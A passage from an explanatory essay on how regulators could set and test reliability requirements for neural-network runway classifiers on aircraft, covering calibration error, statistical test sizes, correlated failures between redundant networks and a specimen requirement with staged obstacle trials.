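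The rule would be fairly easy to follow, since developers already have labelled test data, and temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. It would also have shown that Daedalean's network was overconfident, if the test had included new runways.

### A gap too small to notice

The simplest version of the rule would set a maximum expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a landing classifier is perfectly calibrated on 99 landings in 100. On the remaining one, in haze, it gives a one-in-ten-million chance that the runway is blocked, when the true chance is one in a thousand. This adds

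0.01 × (0.001 − 0.0000001) ≈ 0.00001

to the ECE. A regulator who accepted an ECE of 0.01 would be allowing a gap a thousand times as wide.

The aircraft lands on all the hazy approaches, because the stated risk is well below the one-in-a-million limit from the landing rule. If a collision costs as much as a million go-arounds, the expected loss, averaged over all landings, is

0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10 go-arounds.

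With the correct figure, the aircraft would have gone around in haze, at an average cost of a hundredth of a go-around per landing.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still make many confident errors. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) reports ECEs between 0.004 and 0.011 on three sets of tabular data, but the average number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 still ranged from 99 to 269 per test set. The researchers ranked answers by the model's certainty, the support from similar training examples and the effect of small changes to the input, and the top fifth contained 67% to 74% of the confident errors. However, ranking by the model's certainty alone did slightly better. Many of the errors may therefore have been just above the 0.9 cut-off, where even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about one time in ten.

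Another possible measure is the "silent failure rate" in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), the share of a classifier's errors made with a confidence of at least 0.8. A regulator could not safely rely on this rate alone, because it doesn't show how many confident errors there are. If one classifier makes ten errors, nine of them confident, and another makes 1,000, 200 of them confident, the second has the lower rate (20% against 90%) despite making about 22 times as many confident errors.

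Weather forecasters have a more useful check. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares how many extreme events happened with how many the forecasts implied. For the landing classifier, the implied number is the sum of the stated risks. If it states a risk of one in ten million on every approach, a million approaches should include 0.1 blocked runways. The actual number would be about ten, nearly all in haze, which is 100 times the implied number. A gap that large would be obvious, but to find it, someone has to establish what was on the runway on each of the million approaches.

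### How many landings one in a million takes

Let p be the probability of an error on one landing. If landings are independent, the chance of n landings without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p that would make an error-free run this long only 5% likely:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, an error rate of one in a million needs about three million independent landings without an error to support it. If one error occurs, the total needed rises to 4.7 million. Even a good classifier can fail this test, since one with a true error rate of one in ten million has a 26% chance of making at least one error in three million landings.

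Aviation software faced this problem long before neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from the bugs already found did not help. For one program, their model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

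Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half. By this reasoning, a fleet that has completed three million error-free landings has an even chance of at least one error in the next three million.

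One reply is that testers do have prior opinions, based on how a system was built. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a cautious way to include them. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that the error rate is at most one in ten million, and needs 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million. In the most sceptical case that fits this belief, the rate is either exactly one in ten million or just over one in a million. After n error-free landings, the assessor's confidence is

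0.9e^(−n/10⁷) / (0.9e^(−n/10⁷) + 0.1e^(−n/10⁶)).

This reaches 95% at about 830,000 landings, just over a quarter of three million. The whole reduction comes from the initial 90%, which needs its own evidence. According to a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11-in-12 chance of succeeding again. No maker of landing classifiers appears to have ten such successes.

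Classifiers could also be tested in simulation. Butler and Finelli's figures are for software that makes ten decisions a second, and they acknowledge that a slow system can be practical to test if each test is quick. If each simulated approach took a tenth of a second, a classifier that gives one verdict per approach could get through three million in three and a half days. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on whether the test set-up and the program that decides which answers are right can be trusted. There is good reason to doubt this for runway images, since a detector trained on images from one flight simulator did poorly on images from other programs.

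They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other authors had said they did. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

The most promising way to test a landing classifier may be to measure only how often it calls a blocked runway clear. The chance of a wrong "clear" on an approach is that rate multiplied by the chance that the runway is blocked. If airport records show that runways are blocked on no more than one approach in 10,000, the classifier can be wrong about one blocked runway in 100 and still meet a limit of one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 staged obstacles with no errors, instead of three million landings. The tester must then defend the airport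 records and the choice of obstacles.

### Calibration in each condition

The hazy landings would be easier to find if the regulator required calibration in each condition separately. Multicalibration generalizes this idea and requires calibration on every group in a large collection at once, including groups that overlap.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that the number of examples needed to train a multicalibrated model grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as many examples. An error of 0.01 takes a million examples, and an error of one in a million takes 10¹⁸.

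A regulator could instead name a few conditions, such as haze and low sun, and check the one with the largest calibration error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that measures weighted by group size can make a large error in a small group look small, so it also reports the worst group's ECE. In the landing example, using the worst group's ECE raises the figure from 0.00001 to 0.001, which would still pass a limit of 0.01. Separating the conditions helps only if the regulator also judges the calibration error against the size of the risk.

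Small groups can also mislead in the other direction. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of software that detects faked videos, first found significant calibration gaps between groups of people, but its method of measuring ECE had mishandled tied scores. After correction, each group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. The data covered only 70 people, too few to rule out real gaps of that size. According to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025), many methods for guaranteeing calibration in subgroups need tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

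An auditor can use much less data when looking for a failure. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) treats the audit as a series of bets against the model. Suppose the target is one error per million landings, and an auditor suspects that the error rate in haze is one in 1,000. The auditor starts with a notional stake of 1. Each error multiplies the stake by 1,000, and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.999. If the classifier meets the target, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the auditor stops.

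If the auditor's suspicion is right, there is a 95% chance of an error within 3,000 hazy landings, and one error in that time is enough to push the stake past 20. Exposing this classifier therefore takes thousands of landings, compared with the millions needed to show that a good one meets the target. Zhou and colleagues stress that passing a targeted audit does not certify a system as robust. Certifying robustness requires an auditor who would eventually have found a failure if there was one.

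None of this covers a condition that is missing from the data, as cloud was in the aerial tests described earlier. The best reply is to limit where the system may operate. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an example from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their runway detector was allowed to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000, but the estimated rate was 58 times as high. They suggest that the developer could meet the requirement by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. (They had stopped the calculation early to produce an example of a failure.)

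They also trained the detector on every runway where they expected the aircraft to land, including alternates. This avoids Daedalean's problem with new runways but limits the aircraft to the runways used in training. The estimate still relied on simulation. The real images reserved for certification came from nine flights, and nine flights without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 28%.

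### Large errors in measured positions

Some landing systems output a position or height with a stated uncertainty, so a requirement has to cover how large the errors are as well as how often they occur. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separates these two properties. For a height measurement, they would be whether errors of more than, say, 35 metres occur as often as the system predicts, and whether those errors are as large as it predicts.

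The usual calibration check can miss errors above an operational threshold. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) gives an artificial example with two equally common groups of predictions whose errors cancelled out, so the predictions were calibrated overall but miscalibrated above the threshold. Because there was no overall error to correct, standard recalibration left an average gap of 6.5 percentage points above the threshold. A method that fitted that region separately reduced the gap to 3.6 points.

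On eight real datasets, the separate method modestly reduced the average gap, from 17.4 points to 13.6, while standard recalibration reduced it to 16.5. About one training case in ten exceeded the threshold. When very few cases exceeded it, recalibration sometimes made the results worse. If a landing system exceeds its error limit once in a million approaches, a million records would contain about one example to learn from.

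### A calibrated classifier that detects nothing

Calibration alone would not rule out the useless model mentioned in the first section, which ignores its input and always outputs the base rate. If an airport's runways are blocked on one approach in two million, the model's output is always below the risk limit, so the aircraft lands even when the runway is blocked.

A requirement therefore also needs a minimum detection rate and a limit on unnecessary refusals. Without that limit, a developer could pass with a classifier that refuses every landing. Zoppi and colleagues propose two ratios for classifiers that can withhold answers. One is the share of errors that the classifier withholds, which measures how much safety the refusals provide. The other is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, which measures how often refusals were justified.

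### Why a second network may not help

A developer might add a second network to avoid these difficulties and let the aircraft land only if both networks classify the runway as clear. Most of the gain from the second network depends on the two making independent errors, as the section on regulators explained.

The best-known test of this idea used ordinary software. As Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

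Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a network fails on a particular image. Even if two networks have nothing in common except the task, the chance that both fail on a random image is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The product rule multiplies the two networks' overall error rates, which ignores how those rates vary between images. Suppose 1% of the images are hazy, and each network independently misses 10% of the obstacles in those and none in the others. Each network then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall, so the product rule predicts that both will miss the same obstacle in one case in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

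Similar training data should make this worse, because a type of vehicle missing from one network's images is probably missing from the other's. The evidence from neural networks is less direct. In the cloudy aerial tests, averaging several networks improved calibration only somewhat, which suggests that they often made the same confident mistakes. Daedalean's four networks, however, disagreed more than the company expected. Because these results differ, the overlap in errors has to be measured for each system.

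The rule of three again limits what testing can show about joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester would most likely see no joint failure in a hundred years of testing, and might conclude that the programs fail independently and assume a joint failure rate 1,000 times too low.

A different kind of sensor provides a better check, since haze that hides a truck from a camera may not hide it from radar. But the second sensor must be able to detect the same hazard. Durand and colleagues compare the camera's position estimate with radio and satellite guidance. This can reveal that the aircraft is approaching the wrong place, but neither form of guidance can detect a truck on the runway. Two sensors can also make the same error if both rely on a database with the wrong runway coordinates.

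### Bounds and records

When the fallback does little harm, the system can use a cautious upper bound on the risk instead of a calibrated estimate. The protection levels proposed for cameras are bounds of this kind, although they still depend on an assumed fault rate. An upper bound would work poorly for a Patriot battery, because wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire can both kill people.

Records from service can then test the bound, if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who has gained 95% confidence in a classifier before its first error. If the log records only "one failure", enough error-free service can restore that confidence. But if it records a missed hazard, a sceptic can argue that a good classifier might raise false alarms but would almost never miss a hazard, so this one cannot be good. Under their weaker set of prior assumptions, no amount of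 further service can answer that argument, so the less detailed log leads to a more optimistic conclusion.

The log also has to include the correct answer for each case. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Likewise, a safe go-around does not show whether the runway was blocked, so someone has to check.

### A specimen requirement

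The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from any regulator. It is for a classifier that checks whether a runway is clear, on an aircraft whose pilot can see the runway and overrule the classifier.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | On any approach, the chance that the runway is blocked and the system answers "clear" is at most one in a million. |
| Conditions | The limit applies separately in clear daylight, haze, low sun and rain, at listed airports. The system gives no answer anywhere else. |
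| Statistical confidence | The manufacturer shows 95% confidence in each condition, using approaches that played no part in development. |
| Stated risk | The system never gives a risk lower than the evidence supports. |
| Usefulness | In each condition, the system answers "clear" on at least 98% of approaches to a clear runway. |
| Action | If the risk exceeds the limit, or a monitor detects unlisted conditions, the system withholds "clear". The crew goes around unless they can see that the runway is clear. |
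| Monitoring | The operator records every answer and establishes what was on the runway. One confirmed wrong "clear" suspends use in that condition, and two in a year end the approval. |

The limit applies to the error that matters for the landing, so a developer cannot meet it by being accurate about harmless cases. It covers a whole approach because errors can persist from one frame to the next. Each condition has its own limit because good results from thousands of landings in sunshine could otherwise conceal poor performance in haze.

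The manufacturer could meet the statistical requirement with staged trials. Suppose airport records show, with 97.5% confidence, that the runway is blocked on at most one approach in 10,000. The manufacturer then has to show, also with 97.5% confidence, that the system calls a blocked runway "clear" at most once in 100 trials on average. This takes 367 independent trials with a blocked runway and no wrong "clear", because 0.99³⁶⁷ is about 0.025. Both bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence. Testing four conditions separately would take 1,468 trials, which is expensive but possible.

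For each condition, the airport records would have to cover about 37,000 approaches if the runway was never blocked, and more if it sometimes was. Records from airports without the system would count, since they concern only the runway. In the trials, flying past the same truck 367 times would not be enough, because the obstacles have to vary as real ones do. If people are a tenth of real obstacles but absent from the trials, the system could pass even if it would miss every person on a runway.

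Under the rule on stated risk, if a network outputs one in ten million without the evidence to support it, the system would have to treat that output as one in a million. In the radar example from the first section, the aircraft landed despite a suspicious echo because the camera's risk estimate was so low. If the system starts from one in a million instead, the same echo raises the risk to eight in a million, and the aircraft goes around.

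The monitoring rule is deliberately strict. A fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day and is exactly at the limit would produce a wrong "clear" about once every 2.7 years, so one such error is weak evidence that the system has exceeded the limit. But suspending use in one kind of weather does little harm while investigators look for the cause. If the system met the limit, the chance of two such errors in a year would be only about 5%.

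A new camera, a retrained network or different image-processing software would put the evidence in doubt, as upgrades to mammography equipment did for breast-screening scores. The manufacturer would have to repeat the staged trials before the system could output "clear" again.
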